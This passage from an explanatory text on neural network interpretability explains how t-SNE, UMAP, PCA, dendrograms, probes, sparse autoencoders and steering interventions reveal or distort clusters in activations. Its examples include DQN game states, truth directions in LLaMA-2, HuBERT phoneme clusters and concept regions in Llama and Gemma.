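A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to C. With the two values swapped, the pair subtracts 0.02, and its only cost is that it leaves less probability for other pairs. It is therefore expensive to put neighbours far apart and cheap to put distant points close together. The slope of C with respect to a map point's position yᵢ is

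4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + mᵢⱼ²),

so moving downhill works like a set of springs that pull a pair together when it is too far apart for its similarity and push it apart when it is too close. C has many local minima, and another random start can produce another map, although van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality varied little between runs.

They tested the method on 6,000 images of handwritten digits. The ten digits separated almost perfectly, although the program did not receive the labels, which only determined the colours of the points. Another version also used the other 54,000 images to calculate the similarities. Labelling each digit by its nearest neighbour on that map gave an error of 5.13%, compared with 5.75% for nearest neighbours in the original 784 dimensions.

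### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, justify their method with ideas from topology, but the program itself builds and draws a network of links. It finds the k nearest neighbours of each point and gives each of them the weight

exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ),

where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and σ makes the k weights add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. If point A gives B a weight of 0.5 and B gives A a weight of 0.8, the link between them has the weight 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

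The program then moves the map points until their weights on the page, v, match the original weights, w, as closely as possible. It minimises

Σ [w log(w / v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − v))].

The first term of UMAP's loss function resembles the one in t-SNE. The second directly penalises putting unlinked points close together. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP doesn't divide by a total over all pairs, which makes it faster. On 70,000 images of digits, it took 87 seconds, while a heavily optimised t-SNE program took 1,450.

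McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP "arguably" preserves more of the large-scale structure than t-SNE, but they judged this mostly by eye. They describe UMAP's minimum distance setting, which controls how tightly points can pack on the page, as essentially aesthetic. The tightness of a UMAP cluster therefore depends partly on the value the analyst chooses for this setting.

The methods keep different things:

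| | PCA plot | Dendrogram | t-SNE or UMAP map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | directions of greatest variance | order and height of merges | close neighbours |
| Distance between groups | never more than the true distance | exact, under the chosen linkage rule | no fixed relation to the true distance |
| Loses | variation along other components | groupings that cut across branches | sizes, gaps and densities |

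A PCA plot is a projection, so points can look closer together than they are in activation space but never farther apart. A gap in the plot is therefore a real gap in activation space, although the plot may hide others. A gap in a t-SNE or UMAP map may not be real.

### The Atari map

In 2015, a t-SNE map helped to explain Google DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN). DQN learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels and the score alone, and played about as well as a professional games tester. For each screen, it estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, then usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

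The network's developers recorded the last hidden layer's activation vectors for Space Invaders screens from two hours of play by the network and 30 minutes of play by a person. They ran t-SNE on all the vectors together and printed screenshots beside some of the points. The points from the two players had a similar structure and formed overlapping clusters. The developers concluded that what the network had learned also applied to situations reached by another player, and that the network went through sequences of states like those in human play.

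The second conclusion is safer than the first, because similar screens would give overlapping points to some extent even in an untrained network.

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made more detailed maps of DQNs playing three games. For each game, they recorded 120,000 activation vectors, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA, and ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 30. They coloured the points by the network's estimate of future reward and by features of the game, such as the ball's position. They also drew arrows from each state to the next, much as Elman had joined hidden states into trajectories.

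In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces above the wall. Three clusters on the map held states in which the network was digging the tunnel, and four held states after the tunnel was finished. Once the network entered the digging clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was complete. One of the later clusters existed because of a bug that let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network estimated rewards there to be as high as for a finished tunnel, which Zahavy and colleagues took as a sign that the layer reflected how the game works and not just what the screen looks like.

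In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for air. The clusters of the layer's activations separated states with high and low oxygen, and states with and without a rescued diver. But this did not show that the network had learned the value of rescuing divers. Having a diver on board did not raise its estimate of future reward, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

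The arrows and reward estimates make these interpretations more convincing than the clusters alone would, because neither was an input to t-SNE. However, consecutive screens are nearly identical, so a stretch of play can form a strand on the map regardless of what the network has learned.

### True and false statements

Researchers who study language models often use PCA plots, because the plots can show the same kind of straight-line separation that a linear probe can detect. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used them to look for a difference between true and false statements in the activations of LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. The statements were simple, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada."

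They first used an intervention to choose which hidden states to plot. They ran a model on the false statement about Chicago, replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding one from the same sentence about Toronto, and measured how much the model's answer moved from "false" to "true". One influential group of hidden states was at the last word and the full stop, so they plotted the hidden states for the full stop. In plots for the last word, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true.

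In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the first two components clearly separated true statements from false ones. PCA doesn't use the labels, so the separation can't come from fitting a direction to them, as it could in Bullinaria's discriminant analysis. But the statements in each main dataset followed a single template and varied in little except names and truth. In ordinary text, truth might account for too little of the variance to show up in the first two components.

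The direction separating true from false statements also changed with the kind of statement. At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", were nearly at right angles. In the same model, the directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they were the same. The smallest model, at 7 billion parameters, grouped these comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

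A plot for one dataset can't show that a model has a general representation of truth, so Marks and Tegmark used linear probes to test for one. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes might have detected likely text rather than true text, so the researchers also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tend to be unlikely. Negations are an example, since "France" is the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false.

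Finally, they took the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, and added it to the hidden states for false statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the answers 85% of the way to those for true statements. Subtracting the difference from the hidden states for true statements moved the answers 97% of the way to those for false ones. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, moved the answers only 33% and 52% of the way, although it classified these statements about as accurately. As in Bullinaria's network, a direction that separates two groups well may not be the one the network uses.

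The direction derived from likely and unlikely text also moved the answers by 70% and 54%, which Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain. The intervention alone is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth, and the probes' success on unrelated datasets is stronger evidence. The statements were also uncontroversial, so the experiments could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

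In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest how such a separation could arise. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell them apart predicts later words better. The researchers trained a small one-layer transformer on text with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, but only much later separated true statements from false ones along a line. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. As with the vowels in NETtalk, the statistics of the training text could produce the separation without labels.

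### What the maps distort

The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map means little, because the program adjusts the width σ to the local density. Suppose two clusters are far apart and identical, except that one is ten times as wide. The program gives points in the wider cluster a σ ten times as large, so the neighbour probabilities are the same in both clusters, and they can come out the same size on the map.

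Early proofs about t-SNE concerned whether its maps show clusters that exist in the data. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed how it recovers well-separated clusters. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, pointed out that this analysis showed that each cluster shrinks on the map, but did not rule out that the clusters overlap. They proved the stronger result that sufficiently separated clusters remain apart. But a researcher looking at a map needs the reverse guarantee, that clusters on the map come from clusters in the data.

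Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that no such guarantee exists for the strength of the clusters. They measured strength with the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for a dataset is the average over all points. A score near 1 means tight, distant groups, and a score near 0 means almost no separation. They proved that for any grouped dataset there is another with a score as close to zero as one likes and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps.

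The proof relies on the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change the map. The four letters show why. Give the network four more hidden units, each fully on for one letter and off for the other three. This adds 2 to the squared distance between any two letters. In the formula for p(j|i), the extra factor exp(−2 / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The possible maps stay the same, but the other measures change:

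| | Four letters | With four extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest distance | 0.22 and 0.99 | 1.43 and 1.73 |
| Heights of the forks (complete linkage) | 0.22, 0.32, 0.99 | 1.43, 1.45, 1.73 |
| Silhouette score of {a, e} and {t, s} | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| t-SNE map | two pairs | the same two pairs |

A hidden layer that encodes the identity of each input as well as its class would have this kind of geometry, and t-SNE would leave out the part that distinguishes individual inputs. The dendrogram keeps the same groups but shows how weak they have become. When Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for measurements of 2,638 blood cells, the t-SNE maps were hard to tell apart, but the dendrograms and tables of distances clearly differed.

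The groups in these examples are weak but real, because the closest pairs are still the closest. Random noise in many dimensions increases all distances by roughly the same amount. t-SNE ignores such a shared increase, so it can reveal real groups that the noise would otherwise hide.

Maps can also show structure when the data have hardly any. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, they got strikingly different maps, including clustered ones. Data this close to equidistant can produce every map that t-SNE can draw. They chose the changes deliberately, so this doesn't show how often noise alone would produce such maps. McInnes and colleagues had already given an example with ordinary random data. When they sampled points uniformly at random from a cube and ran UMAP with a small number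 of neighbours, the map showed structure that came only from the sampling, which they compared to seeing constellations in the stars.

Maps can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the map, while a PCA plot hardly changed. If many points are nearly equidistant, their average is only about 0.71 times that distance from each of them, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point. Adding mean vectors to the data before running t-SNE, as an analyst might do to label the groups, is therefore risky. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could still change its clusters considerably.

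The effect also occurs with vectors from language models. Bergam and colleagues mapped 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, using vectors from RoBERTa. Adding 220 harmful points of this kind halved the silhouette score of the articles on the map. Adding 1,100 distant points did not cause similar damage, because t-SNE blends outliers into the other clusters. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the others, while PCA kept most of them separate.

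A better program can't remove all these errors. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that any method that maps data to a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent which points are neighbours in almost all datasets.

### Checking a map

The most useful check is to measure the clusters in the full activation space. An analyst can calculate the silhouette score from the original vectors, or draw a dendrogram or a table of distances beside the map. Running PCA before t-SNE is common, but it doesn't replace this check. In tests on 1,000 points, Bergam and colleagues found datasets that had similar maps but very different silhouette scores even after PCA.

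Changing the perplexity, the number of neighbours and the random seed can reveal clusters that depend on a single setting, such as those in the random cube. It can't show whether a map exaggerates clusters, because the impostor datasets have the same possible maps as the originals at every perplexity. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in picking the best map from several runs, since a map only has to display the data it was made from. It is reasonable to pick the map with the lowest divergence, but not the one with the clearest clusters.

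Comparing the map with one made from data that lacks the structure in question is also informative. One option is to shuffle each hidden unit's activities among the inputs, which keeps each unit's range but breaks the relations between units. Another is to run the same inputs through an untrained network. If either comparison map has similar clusters, the clusters are not evidence of learning. The strongest support comes from information that was not used to make the map, such as the order of states in a game or the effect of an intervention.

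### Neural collapse

Even an accurate map of a classifier's last hidden layer may show little more than its training labels. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied the terminal phase, the period of training after a network has stopped making errors on the training data. They found that as training continued, the last layer's activation vectors for each class shrank towards their mean, and the class means spread out until they were all equally far apart. The output weights lined up with the means, so the network in effect chose the class with the nearest mean.

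If there are K classes and each class mean is at distance 1 from the centre of all the means, then when the collapse is complete, the cosine of the angle at the centre between any two means is −1 / (K − 1), and the distance between them is √(2K / (K − 1)). With ten classes, every angle is about 96° and every distance is about 1.49. In a network that sorts photographs, the mean for cats would be as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks.

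A t-SNE map of this layer would show ten well-separated clusters, but their relative positions would be meaningless. A dendrogram of the ten means would join them all at the same height, with no hierarchy. This geometry reflects the labels, which treat every pair of classes as equally different, just as Rosenberg's output code did for phonemes. A network large enough to memorise random labels should produce equally well-separated clusters for those labels.

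Later work limits where this applies. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the terminal phase, so a map can be partly affected while the network still makes some errors. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as a property of classifiers in particular and reports that it depends on network size, the training loss and how the weights change during training.

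Collapse on the training data also does not always extend to new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse did not occur on test images for a standard image classifier, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on new ones. Maps should therefore show inputs that the network did not train on. Earlier layers are also more informative, because they can keep more of the differences that the labels ignore.

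Like Elman's network, a language model that predicts the next word normally can't reach zero error, so its last layer is unlikely to collapse completely. But a model trained further to sort texts into a few classes can reach zero error on that task, and a tidy map of its last layer may then show only those classes.

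## Clustering inside speech and language models

NETtalk's input was spelling, not sound. Researchers can use networks that process recorded speech to test again whether hidden layers group the sounds of a language and separate vowels from consonants. In *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015) analysed a deep network trained to recognise phonemes. From the first hidden layer onward, they found units that responded selectively to phonetic features, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes a sound. This selectivity became more explicit in deeper layers. Units that preferred the same feature responded to different examples of it, which would help the network recognise a phoneme across different pronunciations.

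This network learned from phoneme labels, so Verschure's objection to NETtalk applies to it too. A network trained on recordings without phoneme labels gives a better test.

### Clusters as training targets

HuBERT is such a network, and clustering is part of its training. The name is short for "Hidden-Unit BERT", after BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, trained it on 960 hours of audiobooks as follows:

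1. Describe each short slice of sound with 39 numbers, called MFCCs, which summarise its mix of frequencies and how that mix is changing.
2. Sort the slices into 100 clusters with k-means, and use each slice's cluster number as its label.
3. Hide roughly half of the audio, in stretches of a fifth of a second or more, and train the network to predict the labels of the hidden slices from the sound around them.
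4. After 250,000 training steps, record the activation vectors in the sixth of the network's 12 transformer layers, and sort them into 500 new clusters with k-means.
5. Train a new network on the new labels for 400,000 steps.

The first labels match phonemes poorly, but Hsu and colleagues argue that consistent labels matter more than correct ones. They tested this by changing which slices counted during training, then training each network further to transcribe speech. With the 100 MFCC clusters as labels, a network got 17.86% of words wrong if only the hidden slices had counted and 96.37% wrong if only the visible slices had, because in the second case it could do well in training just by imitating k-means. To predict a hidden slice, a network has to learn which sounds tend to follow one another, much as Elman's network had to learn which words do.

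### How well the clusters match phonemes

Hsu and colleagues compared the clusters with the true phonemes using a measure called phone-normalised mutual information, or PNMI. It is the share of the uncertainty about a slice's phoneme that disappears once its cluster is known:

PNMI = 1 − H(phoneme | cluster) / H(phoneme),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a, e, t and s are equally common, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Two clusters that separate the vowels from the consonants perfectly leave 1 bit, so PNMI is 0.5. With 40 equally common phonemes, the same division would score at most 0.19.

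| Clusters made from | 100 clusters | 500 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.253 | 0.287 |
| Sixth layer of the first network | 0.575 | 0.686 |

The MFCC clusters are a baseline for how much phoneme information k-means can find in the sound itself. They score only slightly higher than a perfect split into vowels and consonants would. Clusters of the hidden states score much higher, although the network was trained without phoneme labels. With 500 clusters from the ninth layer of the second network, PNMI rose to 0.704.

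Comparing a trained network with an almost untrained one gives further evidence that training matters. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, retrained HuBERT and fitted probes to every layer at many points during training. They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. The best layer's score for identifying 38 phonemes rose from about 0.18 after 100 steps to 0.76 by the end of the second stage. The score for finding the boundaries between phonemes rose much less, from at least 0.65 after 100 steps to 0.76 at the end. A probe's success at finding phoneme boundaries in a trained speech network is therefore weak evidence of learning, and success at identifying phonemes is better evidence.

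The cluster labels also influenced where in the network phonemes were easiest to identify. Probes identified them best from layer 5 after 250,000 steps on the MFCC clusters, and from layer 9 after the same number of steps on the second set of clusters. Tanibata and colleagues attribute the change to the labels because both stages had the same training objective. HuBERT's targets affect the organisation of its hidden layers even though its designers, unlike NETtalk's, did not choose an output code for phonemes.

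A good PNMI score does not mean that each phoneme has its own cluster. *Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis* (2025) found that several of 100 clusters often corresponded to a single speech sound. The number of clusters also affects the scores. Phone purity is the share of slices that would be correct if every cluster were labelled with its most common phoneme, and it reaches 100% when every slice is in its own cluster. Cluster purity is the share of a phoneme's slices that fall in its most common cluster, and it usually falls as the number of clusters grows. In *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders* (2026), increasing the number of clusters from 500 to 10,000 raised phone purity for Tamil from 0.303 to 0.474 but lowered cluster purity from 0.140 to 0.055. Comparing two networks by phone purity makes sense only if they have the same number of clusters.

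Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoPhon*, fixed the number of clusters and tested several networks on 12 languages that were not in the networks' original training data. They trained some further on ten hours of each language. With 256 clusters, average PNMI ranged from 0.47 to 0.65. The researchers then labelled each cluster with its most common phoneme and used the labels to transcribe speech. They counted wrong, missing and extra phonemes as a percentage of the true number, so the error rate can exceed 100%. The lowest average error rate on the six test languages was 62%, or 120% when each phoneme had to have exactly one cluster.

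The strict matching causes much of this difficulty. When Poli and colleagues allowed many clusters per phoneme, frequent sounds such as /a/ took up several. When they allowed only one, some clusters had to represent phonemes they matched badly. They suggest starting with more clusters and merging them hierarchically until the right number remains, which would bring back the dendrogram. A better clustering method may not be enough. *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering* (2025) found that the representations, rather than the clustering method, limit results on the related task of finding words in speech.

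### Vowels and consonants again

Networks that learn from sound do not always separate vowels from consonants at the highest fork. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023) studied two versions of wav2vec, a speech network that sorts slices of sound into 640 discrete units as part of its training. One version was trained on English and the other, XLSR, on many languages. The researchers counted how often each unit occurred for each of about 40 English speech sounds. They then measured the distance between two sounds on a scale from 0, when both have the same mix of units, to 1, when they have no units in common.

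They then built trees with Ward's linkage rule, which at each step makes the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between points and their group averages. The XLSR tree divided first into obstruents and sonorants. A speaker makes an obstruent, such as p or s, by blocking or narrowing the flow of air enough to cause a burst or a hiss. Air flows more freely in sonorants, which include the vowels and m, n, l and w. In the English network, nasals such as m and n joined the obstruents, while l and w stayed with the vowels. The sound most similar to w was l in both networks, and the next four were all vowels.

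The division makes sense acoustically, since l and w have resonances much like those of vowels. It may require little learning, because wav2vec computes these units before the transformer layers that add context. A tree made from MFCCs would show how much of the division is already in the sound. Elman and Zipser's speech network can't help decide between the two divisions. Its only consonants were the obstruents b, d and g, so its "consonant" unit could equally well have been an obstruent unit.

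Vowels and consonants also separate in networks that receive phonemes as symbols. Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *IPA CHILDES & G2P+*, trained small language models to predict the next phoneme in transcripts of speech by and around children, with a separate model for each of 11 languages. The symbols were arbitrary, so the models had no information about sound. The researchers averaged 50 activation vectors for each phoneme and drew dendrograms for Japanese and French. Vowels and consonants separated almost completely, with the Japanese n as the notable exception. Unlike most Japanese consonants, n can come directly before another consonant, which may explain its position.

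They also trained linear probes to detect phonetic features, testing each on a phoneme left out of its training. The feature that roughly separates vowels from consonants gave the best result in all 11 languages. The probes can't have relied on memorised phoneme labels, but Plate's objection to Elman's averages still applies, because vowels tend to follow consonants. The clusters were also weak, with silhouette scores close to zero for every feature.

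*Ab Antiquo* (2019) found a similar pattern in a network that reconstructed Latin words from their descendants in languages such as French and Spanish. The trees of its phoneme vectors divided first into vowels and consonants, but in four of the languages some nasals, liquids such as l, and glides such as w were grouped with the vowels. Together, these trees suggest that the NETtalk split depends on the kind of input. Vowels and consonants occupy different places in a sequence of symbols, so a network that learns sequences separates them. In recorded speech, the difference between hissing or bursting sounds and resonant ones is at least as large as the difference between vowels and consonants.

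### Word clusters in BERT

BERT gives the same word a different activation vector in each sentence, so clustering the vectors can group words by their meaning in context. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, used hierarchical clustering with Ward's rule. They took 250,000 sentences from news articles and left out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. This still left about 210,000 vectors per layer, and they report that clustering 200,000 takes about 400 gigabytes of memory.

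Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 clusters formed from the vectors in BERT's last layer, along with the original sentences. They found a meaningful relation in 243 of them, or 87.1%. Most of their labels concerned meaning, often in fine detail. For example, decimal numbers used as percentages were in one cluster, and those used for sums of money were in the cluster next to it. Another cluster contained "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" along with "mothers" and "aunt", even when the sentences did not reveal anyone's sex.

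The clusters matched standard linguistic categories less often. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match when at least 90% of the words in a cluster belonged to one category. Of the 1,000 clusters, 30% matched a part of speech, such as "plural noun". The share rose to 50% when they merged the parts of speech into nine broader ones. Another 23% matched a pattern of capital letters, and most other kinds of category matched fewer than 10%. Probing only for parts of speech would therefore have missed much of the structure in the layer.

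The 87.1% is harder to interpret because it has no baseline. A cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared anything recognisable, including a spelling pattern, and people easily find something in common between words. Even in BERT's embedding layer, before the model uses any context, the vectors formed many clusters of words with the same letter sequences. The matches with parts of speech are better evidence of what BERT computes, because they were rare in the lowest layers and more common in the middle and upper ones.

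In 2020, Julian Michael, Jan Botha and Ian Tenney trained a classifier on a yes-or-no question and let it form subgroups of the examples. Some subgroups matched familiar linguistic categories and others were new. That year, Roee Aharoni and Yoav Goldberg clustered whole sentences and found that they grouped by the kind of text they came from, such as medical or legal writing. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) used Dalvi and colleagues' procedure to explain a model's predictions, and found that occurrences of the word "trump" belonged to several clusters with different meanings.

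### Regions in larger models

A full hierarchical tree is impractical for the number of activation vectors that researchers now collect. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used 100 million vectors at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, two small language models released in 2024. They began with k-means and then fitted a mixture of factor analysers, which describes each cluster by its centre and by the main ways in which its members vary. An activation vector x in region k is approximately

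x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions that belong to that region, and z gives the position along each of them. It is roughly k-means followed by a separate PCA inside each cluster.

They fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions per layer and used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to describe each region from 25 typical passages. Graduate students labelled a sample to check the descriptions. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", in which the directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as one for film genres. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000. The two models seem to arrange language differently, which an analysis with a single number of clusters could have missed.

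Related regions were often close together. For 61% of the regions checked, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme. Regions for happiness and surprise, for instance, belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. GPT-5-mini and the students could both answer that a region had no pattern, but they rarely did. Either nearly all the regions are coherent, or patterns are too easy to find, as with the BERT clusters.

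### One group or several features

K-means puts each activation vector in exactly one cluster, which works badly when the vector represents several independent properties. For example, the word "baguettes" is plural, French and the name of a food. Suppose a network has one hidden unit for each property, whose activity is 1 if the word has that property and 0 if not. Then "baguettes" is (1, 1, 1), equally far from "baguette" (0, 1, 1), "noodles" (1, 0, 1) and "berets" (1, 1, 0). Together with "noodle", "beret", "hammers" and "hammer", these words form the eight corners of a cube.

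With two clusters, k-means can divide the cube by number, by Frenchness or by food, and all three divisions are equally good. If the activity for French words were 2 instead of 1, the best division would be by Frenchness, and "baguettes" would be grouped with "beret" rather than "noodles". With eight clusters, each word has its own, but the clusters don't show that "baguettes" and "noodles" share two properties. Describing every combination of n such properties takes 2ⁿ clusters but only n directions.

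A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for such directions. In the standard form given by *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), it turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths h, then uses h to rebuild x:

h = ReLU(Ax + b), x̂ = Dh + c.

Training sets the values of A, b, D and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and each column of D is the direction of one feature, with length 1. Training minimises

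‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ,

so the rebuilt vector must be close to the original while the total strength of the features stays low. The number λ sets the balance between the two. In the example, features for "plural", "French" and "food" would describe "baguettes" as the sum of all three, and "noodles" as the sum of "plural" and "food".

This is one possible solution, but it does not always give the lowest total in the formula. Three features at strength 1 add 3λ, while a single feature that points directly at "baguettes" rebuilds the same vector at strength √3 and adds only 1.73λ. A sparse autoencoder with room for enough features may therefore learn one for each combination, which is close to what k-means does. *SplInterp* (2025) shows mathematically that sparse autoencoders generalise k-means. In its test on 100 points in three groups, sparse autoencoders rebuilt the points more accurately than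 k-means, but less accurately than k-means with a separate PCA in each cluster. The difference between the methods also depends on the number of features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used sparse autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features to cluster sentences in a model's reasoning.

*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) found that the activation vector for one slice of sound encodes the current phoneme and up to two on either side, with separate directions for each position. With 40 phonemes and five positions, there are over 100 million possible combinations. 200 directions would be enough to represent them, but clustering would need a separate cluster for each one, so HuBERT's 500 clusters must leave out most of this context.

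### Comparing regions with sparse autoencoders

Regions have an advantage when a concept does not correspond to a single direction. A sparse autoencoder can spread such a concept over many features without showing that those features belong together. Shafran and colleagues compared their regions with published sparse autoencoders for the same two models. For each method, they split 50 activation vectors into parts and judged which parts were interpretable in context. On average, the interpretable parts made up 96% of the parts' combined length for the regions and 29% for the sparse autoencoders.

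The gap is large, but the comparison is biased towards regions. A region splits a vector into only two parts, the centre and the offset from it. Every centre includes the average of all activations, which adds to the interpretable length but carries no information about a particular word. The tests also differed. For the offset, the students compared a vector's nearest neighbours in the region with the farthest points, a contrast wide enough to see easily. For the sparse autoencoders, a language model judged whether an existing description of each feature fitted the passage, so a useful feature with a poor description would fail.

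An easily described feature is also weak evidence that a model has learned something. A common automated score for sparse autoencoders has a language model describe a feature from examples and then use the description to predict which new passages activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores can be as good for networks with random weights as for trained ones. One likely reason is that even a random network produces different activations for different words. A feature that responds to the word "in" is easy to describe and predict, even if the network has learned nothing about prepositions. Kolen's untrained recurrent networks had raised a similar problem. The narrow regions in Gemma should also be compared with an untrained model.

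### Moving an activation to another cluster

An intervention can test whether a network uses the difference between two clusters. There are two simple ways to move an activation vector x from cluster A, with mean μ_A, towards cluster B, with mean μ_B:

- add the difference between the means, as Marks and Tegmark did, giving x + (μ_B − μ_A);
- mix x with the new mean, giving (1 − α)x + αμ_B, where α is between 0 and 1.

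In the cube of eight words, the mean of the singular words is (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the mean of the plural words is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Adding the difference between these means keeps a point's position within its cluster, so it turns "baguette" into exactly "baguettes". Mixing gradually removes that position, and at α = 1 it gives (1, 0.5, 0.5), which is plural but no longer identifies the word.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, used the first method on speech networks. They began by checking whether differences between sounds were consistent. If voicing is a direction, the vector for d minus the vector for t plus the vector for p should be close to the vector for b. They tested 236 such sets of four English sounds. A set passed if the calculated vector was closer to the real sound than other, randomly chosen sounds were, though not as close as another recording of the same sound.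 In HuBERT's last layer, 94% of the sets passed, compared with 19% for MFCCs.

They then intervened in a related network, WavLM. To get a voicing direction, they subtracted the average vector of unvoiced consonants from that of voiced ones. They added different amounts of it to the vectors for one consonant in a recording, and a vocoder, which is a separate network, turned the result back into sound. They did the same for seven other features, with 3,000 altered recordings each. For all eight, the measured sound changed in the direction that phonetics predicts. Adding lip rounding to the vowel of "beat" produced the lower resonances of a rounded front vowel, which English does not have. Because the vocoder produced these sounds, the experiment shows that another network can use these directions, but not that WavLM itself does.

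In the experiments of Shafran and colleagues, the language model produces the output itself, so they are a more direct test of what the model uses. One set of tasks concerns facts about places, such as which continent a city is in. The researchers replace parts of the activation vector for one place with the corresponding parts for another, and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. If the parts are only the centres of the regions, this amounts to moving the vector from one cluster's mean to another's. A further task tests whether the model has encoded the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. In each case, a separate procedure learns which parts to exchange. These are the percentages correct for Gemma:

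| | Sparse autoencoder | Centres only | Centres and directions | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 86 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 59 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of the answer | 64.9 | 39 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

For facts about places, exchanging only the centres worked as well as also exchanging the directions inside the regions, so the model evidently uses the difference between these clusters when it answers. The position of the correct option depends on differences inside the regions, since accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without them. The model therefore uses a distinction that the cluster means barely show, whereas the usual worry about cluster trees is that they show distinctions the network does not use.

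An intervention can fail for several reasons. The clusters may differ in a way that does not affect the output, as "pine" and "pint" did in the earlier example with two hidden units. The network may also have another copy of the information, or the cluster mean may not be a realistic activation. If a cluster's points form a ring, for example, their mean is in the empty middle. Dalvi and colleagues found a related problem in BERT, where assigning new words to the cluster with the nearest mean was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes.

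Steering also succeeds more easily when the output only has to match a broad theme. Shafran and colleagues used the second method, mixing an activation vector with a region's centre, to steer what a model wrote after the words "I think that". They tried 15 strengths for each region, had another language model rate the texts for fluency and for how well they matched the region's theme, and kept the score from the best strength. The median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except in one Llama layer where the regions did less well. Adding a sentence that named the topic to the prompt worked better than either method. Mixing in a centre also removes some of the original vector, so a fluent text about films shows that the model can write from that region, but not that it kept the rest of what it had encoded.
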